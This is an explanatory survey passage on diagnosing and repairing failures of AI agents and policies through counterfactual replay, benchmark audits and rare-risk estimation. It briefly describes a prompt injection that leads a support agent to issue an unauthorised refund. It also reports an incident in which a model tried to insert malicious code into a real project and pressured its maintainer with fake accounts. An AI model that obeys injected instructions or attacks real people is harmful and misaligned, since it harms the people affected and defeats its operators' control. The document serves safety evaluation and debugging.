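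Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that many earlier methods avoid this problem by assuming one particular causal model. Their method calculates the range across all models that fit the data and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. They add assumptions to keep the ranges from becoming too wide. One is that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely under the alternative action. In the example, this would lower the upper limit to 70%, but the assumption may be wrong.

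The estimated cure rates may be wrong too. If the records are also consistent with B curing only 55% of patients, the lower limit falls to zero, because A might cure everyone whom B cures. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) handle both problems together in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They look for the fewest changed actions that would have achieved the desired expected reward under every model consistent with the data. In their sepsis example, according to the best estimate, changing one dose prevents a bad outcome, but other models that fit the data predict the same outcome whatever the dose. The change therefore does not meet their standard, and the records do not justify blaming the original dose for the outcome.

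## Replaying language-model agent runs with one step changed

An exact search for the fault has to list every action the agent could take and every possible result. A language-model agent's actions are mostly text, so there are far too many to list. Instead, developers usually read the trace of a failed run, or ask another language model to read it, to pick out the step that looks responsible. A better test is to change that step and rerun the agent from there.

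### Why reading a trace is unreliable

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a customer message with a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund does the damage, but it only carries out the decision from the previous step. The paper uses this example to show that the step that does the damage is usually not the step where the agent decided on it.

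Long runs also contain many mistakes that do not matter. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 failed runs. Annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, but blamed only one error per run for the failure. Of the other errors, the agents later repaired 62%, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect. The remaining 31% persisted to the end, which makes them easy to mistake for the cause.

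Qi and colleagues then asked seven language models to name the responsible step in 869 failed runs. The models' average accuracy across seven sets of runs ranged from 20% to 31%. On coding runs, which averaged 120 steps, no model exceeded 17.4%. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may do better.

### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

Failure-attribution benchmarks score a model by how often the step it names matches the benchmark's label. Two audits from October 2026 found that a model may need very little understanding of the run to score highly.

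*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that handled airline bookings and retail orders. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. In most of these runs, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. No step in such a run made success impossible, so by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

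To find out how many failures had a decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif checked whether the correct actions could still complete the task after each change the agent made to the database. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a change that ruled out success. On these failures, rules that pick a step by its position did little better than chance. The high accuracy rates are also specific to runs where agents give up. For an agent that more often made harmful changes, always naming the last step was right only 15% of the time.

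The convention can make a competent judge seem inaccurate. In one set, a language model agreed with the labels on 41% of runs, and on 85% after Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counted as the decisive step. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that uses only step numbers from each method's accuracy. On the three sets dominated by giving up, every method they tested was less accurate than that rule.

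Some benchmarks plant an error in a run so that the faulty step is known with certainty. Who&When Pro does this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the planted errors leave obvious cues. In 310 of 311 runs of a text-game agent, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the error, so the last step with any reasoning was almost always the faulty one. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found the error in all 311 runs, and in 95% of runs by another agent. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% of the text-game errors.

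Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, leaving the error where it was. Judges trained on the benchmark's labels had scored at least 99.7% before this change, and their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The scores of judges without that training fell by at most 9 points. The trained judges had apparently learned to notice where the reasoning stopped instead of checking each step against the rest of the run.

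### Replacing one action and adding a placebo

Counterfactual replay does not need a label, because it tests whether a proposed correction works. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use the following procedure:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's history to the moment before step t.
2. Carry out a replacement action a′ instead of the agent's original action aₜ, and show the agent the result.
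3. Let the same agent continue without help until it finishes, and repeat this k times from the same point.
4. Do the same again with the original action aₜ. This is the placebo.
5. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

If Y is 1 for a continuation that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, the score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

repair(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

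where each sum runs over k continuations. The placebo is necessary because a language-model agent acts partly at random and may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. A method without a placebo would have credited those successes to the correction.

In one of their runs, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Different models proposed different corrections, and each correction and its placebo had five continuations:

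| Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The first score is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or 80 points. The last score is negative because the original refund was correct and the proposed change made it wrong.

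Five continuations give only a rough estimate. If looking up the order had made no difference, all three successes would have come from the same version of the run about one time in six. A split of five successes to one would happen by chance about one time in 21. A tester who cares about a single run should use more continuations, while a benchmark can average over many runs.

### Thirteen models in a simulated back office

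Canale and Soulis built their benchmark, ReplayRCA, on a simulated online retailer called OpsWorld. Agents use 15 tools to read records and documents, issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock levels. The tasks cover late deliveries, product recalls and damaged goods, and contain traps such as an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name. At the hardest of six levels, some information appears only in images. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent, so the score does not depend on a judge model.

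The benchmark includes only failures that agents are unlikely to avoid by luck. An agent had to fail a task at least twice in three attempts. Canale and Soulis then replayed its original action at the first irreversible step five times, and kept the failure only if at most one continuation succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

Each of 13 models read the complete failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The models could not send instructions to the agent, because the program removed or shortened any free text. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant, so the results do not establish a ranking.

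Most models ran at maximum reasoning effort, but the Claude models ran at a lower setting because at maximum effort they filled the output limit before answering. When Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at maximum effort with a larger output limit, its score rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points, a gain almost as large as the original gap between the best and worst models.

There were five failures that no model repaired in any continuation. Choosing the most successful model for each failure would have brought the success rate to only 72.3%. Failures with at least three kinds of error in the final state were especially hard to repair. Their average repair was 13.4 points, compared with 73.5 when the run lacked only a refund and a proper email.

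The last-step shortcut does not work here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points, a loss of 17.1. Yet models that chose the last step themselves were very successful:

| Position of the changed step | Proposed corrections | Success with original action | Success with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the run | 62 | 19% | 66% |
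| Second quarter | 50 | 5% | 40% |
| Third quarter | 206 | 2% | 29% |
| Last quarter, before the final step | 357 | 9% | 48% |
| Final step | 117 | 0% | 90% |

Models mostly chose the final step when the run was missing only one action at the end, which was easy to supply. The step's position alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a correction would work elsewhere.

How often a model agreed with the others about the responsible step also didn't reliably indicate how well it could repair a run. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, on 87% of the failures, but came eighth in causal repair. To fix a run, a model must choose both the right step and a useful action to take there.

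In a second test, models watched runs in progress and could replace one irreversible action without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same failures, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 45.2 points when it intervened after a run had ended but only 30.6 when it intervened during the run. In the live test, it often intervened early by making the agent look something up, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between them.

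All these results come from one simulated company, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. A stronger agent failed too rarely and too inconsistently to supply any suitable cases, so it is unknown whether stronger agents' failures are harder to repair.

### How DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay differ

Several methods replay runs to explain failures rather than to score models. DoVer (Ma and colleagues, 2025) is for teams of agents under a coordinator. According to Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), DoVer first uses the log to form a theory of what went wrong, then tests the theory by changing the run. Their own method, CausalFlow, tries corrections to individual steps without forming a theory first. Shah's Causal Agent Replay has the agent make the same decision again.

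| Method | What it changes | How it gets the new outcome | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | A plan or message that the log makes suspect | Resumes the run from a saved checkpoint | The theory about what went wrong |
| CausalFlow | One step, using up to three corrections written by a language model | Runs the later steps, or predicts their outcome | At least one correction would have led to success |
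| Causal Agent Replay | One decision, redrawn from the same agent | Lets the agent continue many times | The outcome depended on how that decision turned out |

CausalFlow reported repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). But it ran the corrected version only in programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For mathematics, web questions and medical browsing, it predicted whether the correction would work. If the predictor wrongly approved 20% of useless corrections, and its errors were independent, a harmless step would have a 49% chance of being wrongly blamed for the failure after three attempts. The programming figures are also inconsistent, listing 523 successes and 488 failures (1,011 in total) among 947 problems.

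Redrawing a decision has a different complication, because it also gives the agent another chance at every later decision. Suppose the support agent's decision to refund goes wrong half the time and no other step affects the outcome. Redrawing that decision lowers the failure rate from 100% to 50%. Redrawing the earlier order lookup also lowers it to 50%, because the agent then has to make the refund decision again. Redrawing the later call that issues the refund leaves the rate at 100%. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, here the decision to refund.

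This approach finds decisions that the agent could easily have made differently. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, resampling the decision has no effect and the method misses the mistake. Causal Agent Replay can also force a particular action, but then someone has to know which action might be better.

### Changing one fact of the situation

Replay can also test an agent's reason for acting, by changing the fact the reason depends on while keeping the task the same. If the behaviour stays the same, the reason probably does not explain it. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability with internet access at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. The incident raised the question of whether the model's stated reason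 explained what it did.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This belief appeared to explain the attacks. If it did, the model should hold back when it recognises that real people would be harmed.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines why the model acted as it did. For the accompanying technical report, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the model in simulated copies of the original test and asked it directly about the test's scope. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

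This is evidence against the model's stated reason, but not conclusive evidence, because the model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumes during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Comparing how often a model attacks in two versions of a situation takes many runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 original runs, or 21%, so one replay without such an action would be very weak evidence that the changed step mattered. To detect a fall from 21% to 10%, a tester would need about 170 runs of each version, with the same error risks as in the earlier comparison of two policies.

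Testers can also change the source of a statement. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved identical false claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from other sources, such as a user or a tool. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A reader of the original trace might have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge to correct the claims.

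### When the world cannot be restored

A replay is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed rule in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The saved and restored states were identical byte for byte, but the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

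The saved states did not record how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers, so the restored runs had different tool failures from the originals. Restoring that position removed every difference. The restored copies always agreed with one another, and the final grade was the same in every case, so comparing only the copies or only the grades would have missed the problem. The experiment does not show how much such differences would affect a language-model agent.

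ReplayRCA avoids this problem by repeating every recorded action from the start and checking that each result matches exactly. Real environments rarely allow that. An agent cannot unsend an email, and a website may have changed since the run. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses mock versions, but a mock tool has to generate a new result whenever the changed run makes a call that the original did not. Companies also update the models they host, so the original agent may no longer exist.

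Editing an agent's history without restoring the environment to match can make the two contradict each other. If an agent deleted a file at step 5 and the tester rewrites the history to say it kept the file, the file will still be missing. The agent's later confusion may then come from the contradiction and not from the original mistake.

### Many chances to find a repair

Trying many changes makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and sent the user's later messages again. In 63.7% of 237 conversations, at least one such replacement improved the result.

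Li and colleagues tested about six replies per conversation. If an unedited replay improved the result 10% of the time, six independent replays would include at least one improvement 47% of the time. They therefore replayed some conversations unedited with one of the models, Qwen3-14B. On average, the edits helped more than unedited replay, but this control does not show how many of the individual improvements in the full set were caused by the edits.

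### Failures with several causes

Changing one action can miss a cause when a run contains two mistakes and either is enough to make it fail. If an agent refunds the wrong amount and also emails the wrong customer, the run still fails when only one mistake is corrected, so each correction has a repair score of zero. Some of the five failures that no model repaired in ReplayRCA may be of this kind.

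The opposite problem arises when a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing from the first step onwards lowers the failure rate from 100% to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and redrawing only the second lowers it to 30%. These effects of 91 and 70 points add up to 161, although redrawing everything changes the rate by only 91 points.

Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be considered. Fixing the first step at its recorded mistake raises the failure rate from 9% to 30% if the second step is free, and from 30% to 100% if the second step is also fixed. The average increase is (21 + 70)/2 = 45.5 points. The second step gets the same share, and together they account for the full 91-point rise from 9% to 100%.

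On an artificial model with this structure, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two relevant steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. It has not been tested in a comparable way on real agent failures, where nobody knows the correct shares. A run of 20 steps also has more than a million possible combinations, so the calculation becomes slow for long runs and the program has to estimate the shares from a sample.

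### A repair is not always the cause

Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and refunds the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or enter the right amount at step 40 may repair the run, and replay counts both changes as repairs. An operator who wants to save this run may prefer the later repair, but a developer who wants to prevent similar failures needs to know that the agent skipped the policy.

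A successful repair can also rely on hindsight, because the model proposing the correction has read the whole run. If the right amount first appeared at step 50, entering it at step 40 would work, but the agent could not have known to do so. The tester should therefore check whether the information behind the correction was already in the agent's history, or whether the agent had a good reason to look it up.

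## Testing whether the failure recurs, and repairing it

A successful replay shows how to correct one run. Before changing the agent, a developer needs to know whether it would make the same mistake in other cases. Rerunning the same case measures how often the agent fails there, but it may fail every time because of something peculiar to that case. The developer therefore also needs to test different cases that share the suspected cause.

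### Building tasks that share one cause

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates this for language-model agents. Its program takes a benchmark task the agent has failed and builds a new version with a different setting but the same question and required result. Each version has an instruction, a working environment, a checker that tests whether the result is correct, and a reference solution.

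The program first checks that the reference solution passes and that a run that does nothing fails. These two runs catch broken tests but miss shortcuts, because neither run tries any. A language model therefore also reviews the instruction and the checker. Over 1,451 rounds of test building, the two runs ruled out 349 candidates and the model's review ruled out another 638. The most common defect was a shortcut that passed the checker without doing the intended work.

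When the agent fails a valid test, a language model writes an explanation of the error. The explanation identifies the wrong or missing action, the stage of the task, the condition that triggered the error and the action that would have corrected it. ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, data, tools or output format. The agent attempts each sibling, and a language model judges whether the same error happened again.

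ProbeAgent classes an error as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings tested, and as task-specific if it recurs in none. Anything in between is weak evidence. If fewer than three siblings are tested, the explanation stays unverified.

Suppose an agent computes a total but stops without saving the required report. The suspected trigger is having to deliver a file after finishing a calculation. Three siblings might turn out as follows:

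| Sibling task | What the agent does | Same error? |
|---|---|---|
| Query a database and save the answer as JSON | Finds the answer and stops | yes |
| Summarise a spreadsheet in a text file | Computes the summary and stops | yes |
| Analyse a log and save a table | Tries to save the table, but the write fails | no |

The error recurs in two of the three sibling runs, so it counts as agent behaviour. All three runs end with a missing file, but a file that is missing because of a failed write needs a different repair.

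An error counts as recurring on a sibling if it appears in any attempt. With three attempts per sibling, an error that occurs in 30% of runs has a 73% chance of meeting the rule on three siblings. An error that occurs in 10% of runs has an 18% chance of meeting it and a 39% chance of appearing in none of the siblings. A rare error can therefore also be labeled "task-specific".

Recurrence also doesn't prove that the suspected trigger is the cause. An agent that often stops early on any task would show the same recurrence. To rule this out, the tester could add siblings without the trigger, such as the same calculations with the answer given in a chat message.

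### What ProbeAgent found

Huang and colleagues tested 22 agent configurations, which combined 15 models with seven scaffolds, and collected 1,244 failures. Of 239 explanations considered for sibling testing, 119 were tested before the budget ran out:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Met the rule for agent behaviour | 20 |
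| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and about a fifth met the rule. A plausible explanation of a single trace is therefore weak evidence of a stable habit.

ProbeAgent also groups failures by cause. It converts each failure's explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, links explanations with similar numbers, and asks a language model about borderline pairs. A chain of links can join unrelated failures, so the program splits any group whose members are not clearly more similar to one another than to failures outside the group. Without this step, 650 of 961 failures ended up in one group.

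The result was 565 groups. For 536 of them, a language model wrote a description that fitted every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. These descriptions are much more specific than ordinary categories. For example, the category "incomplete" covered 264 of the 961 failures, and these came from 163 groups. Some of those agents had planned a tool call but not made it, while others had kept researching and never written the file.

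However, 361 of the 565 groups contain only one failure, and 404 have no sibling test to check whether the failure would happen again.

Two people rated descriptions of 30 failures, seeing each failure once with its own description and once with a similar one from another group. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the others. These ratings support the wording of the descriptions, but the raters did not check whether the siblings kept the trigger or whether the errors recurred.

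Those steps rest on the judgement of a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which built and reviewed the tests, explained the failures, compared borderline pairs and wrote the descriptions. It reviewed the tests in a separate session, but the same model may overlook the same defects twice. When Huang and colleagues checked 20 environments by hand, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. An agent that fails because the checker requires spacing the task didn't specify has not made a mistake worth repairing.

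### Changing single decisions

Once a tester has located a fault, the most direct repair is to change that one decision. This is hard in a neural network, where any weight may affect the decision in any state. Cascioli and colleagues instead repair policies made of decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the state until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint that holds a score for every action. The policy adds the scores from all its trees and takes the action with the highest total.

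Their program looks for new leaf scores ν′ that stay as close as possible to the old scores ν:

minimise Σ |ν′ − ν|, subject to T′(s, a) < max over other actions b of T′(s, b) for every known fault (s, a)

Here T′(s, a) is the new total for action a in state s. The condition requires some other action to have a higher total than the faulty one, but that action need not be safe. Suppose the truck's totals at position 6 and speed 3 are 0.9 for accelerating, 0.8 for holding the speed and 0.7 for braking. The smallest repair makes the truck hold its speed, and it still crashes. The program therefore searches for faults again after every repair and keeps all the earlier conditions. In the next round it finds that holding the speed is also a fault, which leaves only braking.

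Changing a leaf also affects every other state that reaches it, so a repair can correct similar faults that the search never found. To measure this, Cascioli and colleagues compared changing a leaf with penalizing the faulty action only in the exact faulty state. The table shows one version of each of four tasks. "Unsafe" is the percentage of starting states from which the policy can fail, and "goal" is the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

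| Task | Unsafe before | Unsafe, new leaf scores | Unsafe, exact-state penalties | Goal before | Goal, new leaf scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a one-way line | 100.0 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Following a car | 22.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Airbus logistics | 100.0 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Stacking blocks | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 |

In the truck task, the exact-state repair corrected all 11,349 known faults, yet the policy remained unsafe from 95.3% of starting states. The truck and car results come from starting states that were not used in the repair. The other two tasks had too few starting states to set some aside for testing.

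The main side effect of the repair appeared in block stacking, where the policy no longer failed from any tested start but often looped without ever finishing. Cascioli and colleagues describe this as the only exception to their finding that improving safety did not reduce performance, but in a truck task the share of runs reaching the goal also fell, from 17.2% to 13.8%.

### Retraining on failing traces

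Repairing a neural policy usually means retraining it. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta proposed an early method for this in 2021, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*. The method searches for failures using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier tests and uses it to choose the next one, favouring settings likely to come closer to a violation than any tested so far. The search excludes the area around each known failure so that it finds new ones.

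They then train a second policy that starts just before each violation and learns to avoid it. Finally, they adjust the original policy towards the second policy's actions in small steps, with a limit on how far each step can change it. The table shows how many failures a search of up to 200 tests found. The original policy's figures are averages over 20 searches.

| Task | Original policy | Trained only on failing traces | Retrained from scratch on both kinds of trace | Adjusted original |
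|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 174 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 80 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 41 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

Training only on failing traces made the walker much worse, because the new policy never learned the original's ordinary behaviour. The adjusted policies did best in three tasks. The pendulum result is unclear because Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that the adjusted policies had no failures, but their table lists 89. The follow-up search used the same method and range of settings as the first, so it could have missed other kinds of failures.

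### Checking a repair

A repair can fix the known case without removing the flaw. Suppose a developer tries to repair the earlier truck, which accelerates whenever at least 5 positions remain, by raising that threshold to 7 or 10. The goal is still to stop anywhere from position 8 to the end of the line.

| Line ends at | Role in the check | Threshold 5 (original) | Threshold 7 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
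| 11 | Minimal case | crashes | stops at 9 | stops at 4, short of the goal |
| 12 | Sibling | crashes | stops at 9 | stops at 4, short of the goal |
| 10 | Ordinary task | stops at 9 | stops at 9 | stops at 1, short of the goal |
| 13 | Found by a new search | crashes | crashes | stops at 9 |

A threshold of 7 passes the first three checks and fails the fourth. A threshold of 10 prevents all three of the original policy's crashes but makes the policy fail the one task that the original completed. No fixed threshold corrects the underlying flaw, which is that the policy ignores its speed when deciding whether to accelerate.

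After a repair, the minimal case needs enough reruns to rule out luck. If the agent used to fail it in 10% of runs, it would still pass 28 runs in a row about 5% of the time after a repair that did nothing. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) proposes also removing the repair to see whether the failure returns, which guards against crediting the repair with the effect of some other change. Howard has not tested this proposal experimentally.

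Some siblings should not be used to design the repair. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), researchers wrote error checks after inspecting one agent's failures, so those runs could not also measure how well the checks worked. On runs by another model, the unchanged checks caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on the 10 successes. But the tasks were the same, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the checks would work on new ones.

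A repaired agent should also be compared with the unrepaired one on ordinary tasks, because a repair can cause new failures. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested edits to the prompts, knowledge and settings of a customer-service agent that had failed 83 tasks and completed 31. When a language model chose among five prepared edits, the agent completed 36% of the tasks it had failed, compared with 12% when they reran it unchanged. But it now failed 19% of the tasks it had completed. With their own method, which learned from 5,280 runs with different combinations of edits, the agent completed 63% of the tasks it had failed and failed 3% of those it had completed.

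The edits may not have caused the 19%, because the unchanged agent was unreliable too. Its overall success rate on the rerun was 28.7%, which implies that it failed about 27% of the tasks it had completed before. A single earlier success may have been luck, so a tester should run ordinary tasks several times both before and after a repair.

These checks should be run with the same agent that will use the repair. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) compared ways of choosing which action to replace in failed runs by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In simulated household tasks, the success rate was 25 percentage points lower when the choice was based on test runs by the larger Qwen2.5-14B instead of the small model. In one example, the larger model succeeded without a correction that the small model needed, so its runs showed no benefit from that correction.

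The last step is to search the repaired agent for failures again, preferably with a different method. KataGo's retrained versions resisted the original opponent but lost to newly trained ones. In one of Cascioli and colleagues' truck tasks, repeated fuzzing and repair left the policy unsafe from 29.3% of starting states. They then added a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove that no unsafe run exists and returns an unsafe run if it finds one. Repairing the faults in the runs it found reduced the figure to zero, and the verifier proved the final policy safe within the model of the task. The verifier ran out of time or memory on many of the other tasks, so for those policies a measured rate of zero means only that the tests found no failure.

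## What an audit can miss

An audit can find no failures even when some exist. If the tests were chosen at random, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate. For other kinds of search, such a bound needs other evidence.

### What clean random runs show

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

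(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one failure in a million uses takes three million runs without a failure.

The calculation is valid only if the test oracle catches every failure. If the oracle misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The runs must also be independent. Testing 100 tasks ten times each gives 1,000 runs, but if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeats add no information and the limit is 3/100, or 3%.

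The tests must also come from the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 10% of icy trips and 0.01% of dry ones. In autumn, when 1% of trips are icy, its failure rate is 0.11%, and there is a 33% chance that 1,000 trips include no failures. In winter, when 30% of trips are icy, the rate rises to 3%, ten times the 0.3% limit that the tester calculated in autumn.

A search for failures breaks the same condition because it chooses its tests. A thousand tests without a failure may be much stronger evidence than a thousand random ones if the search chose the most dangerous situations, but they may be almost no evidence if a misleading reward steered it towards safe ones. The tester cannot tell which happened from the number of tests.

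### Correcting for a biased search

A tester can still estimate a failure rate from tests that favour dangerous situations, by weighting each failure. Uesato and colleagues did this with their failure predictor. The general formula for importance sampling is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of situation xᵢ in real use, and q is its probability in the tests. Suppose half of the robot's tests are icy, compared with 1% of its autumn trips. Each icy failure then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 1,000 tests produce 50 failures, all on ice, the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%.

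The tests must include every kind of situation in which the policy can fail. If the tester leaves out dry trips, failures on dry ground add nothing to the estimate, however common they are. If the tester includes very few, any dry failure gets a huge weight, but most batches of tests contain none, so most estimates are too low. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that estimates tend to be too low when the tests concentrate on one kind of failure. They suggest running a separate batch of random tests to set an upper limit.

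*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to the answers a model gives to a single request. A model that refuses once may comply on a later attempt. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with randomness turned off. With 10,000 random attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

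Angell and colleagues avoid so many attempts by altering the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often. They sample answers from this altered model and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimates far below one in 10,000 are less certain, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check them.

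Small changes in wording had large effects. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request. The method also requires the model's weights and a reliable judge. The experiments covered only small models that answered without extended reasoning.

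*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a program that estimates the probability of rare, severe behaviour using only the model's answers. RareTrap starts with random prompts and keeps those that produce the most severe behaviour. It then varies these to generate more prompts that produce behaviour at least as severe, and repeats the process. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10%, and 40% of the final prompts cross the chosen threshold, the estimated probability that a random prompt crosses it is 0.1³ × 0.4 = 0.04%.

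RareTrap estimated how often 12 models gave extremely long answers, using as few as 200 calls. But it builds its prompts by turning random numbers into pieces of text, so the prompts do not resemble what people write. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often such long answers occur in real use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

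Another approach is to measure the risk of each request in a small test and predict the risk of the riskiest request in a much larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest risks often follow a regular pattern. If p is the chance that a request produces the behaviour, −log p for the riskiest request tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

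Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance (10⁻⁸) of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance (10⁻²), and the riskiest of 100,000 a one in 10 chance (10⁻¹). After release, at least one request could therefore often produce a behaviour that testers never saw.

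Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in sets of 100 to 1,000, then forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Because each forecast depends on only ten requests, an unusual test set can distort it.

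The method assumes that requests after release come from the same source as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the highest risk in new requests, but they had split a single collection of reworded requests at random, which guaranteed that the two parts were similar. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets at most 1,000 times larger than the original. Deployed models may receive billions of requests, so using the method at that scale assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the tested range.

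### Forecasts checked after release

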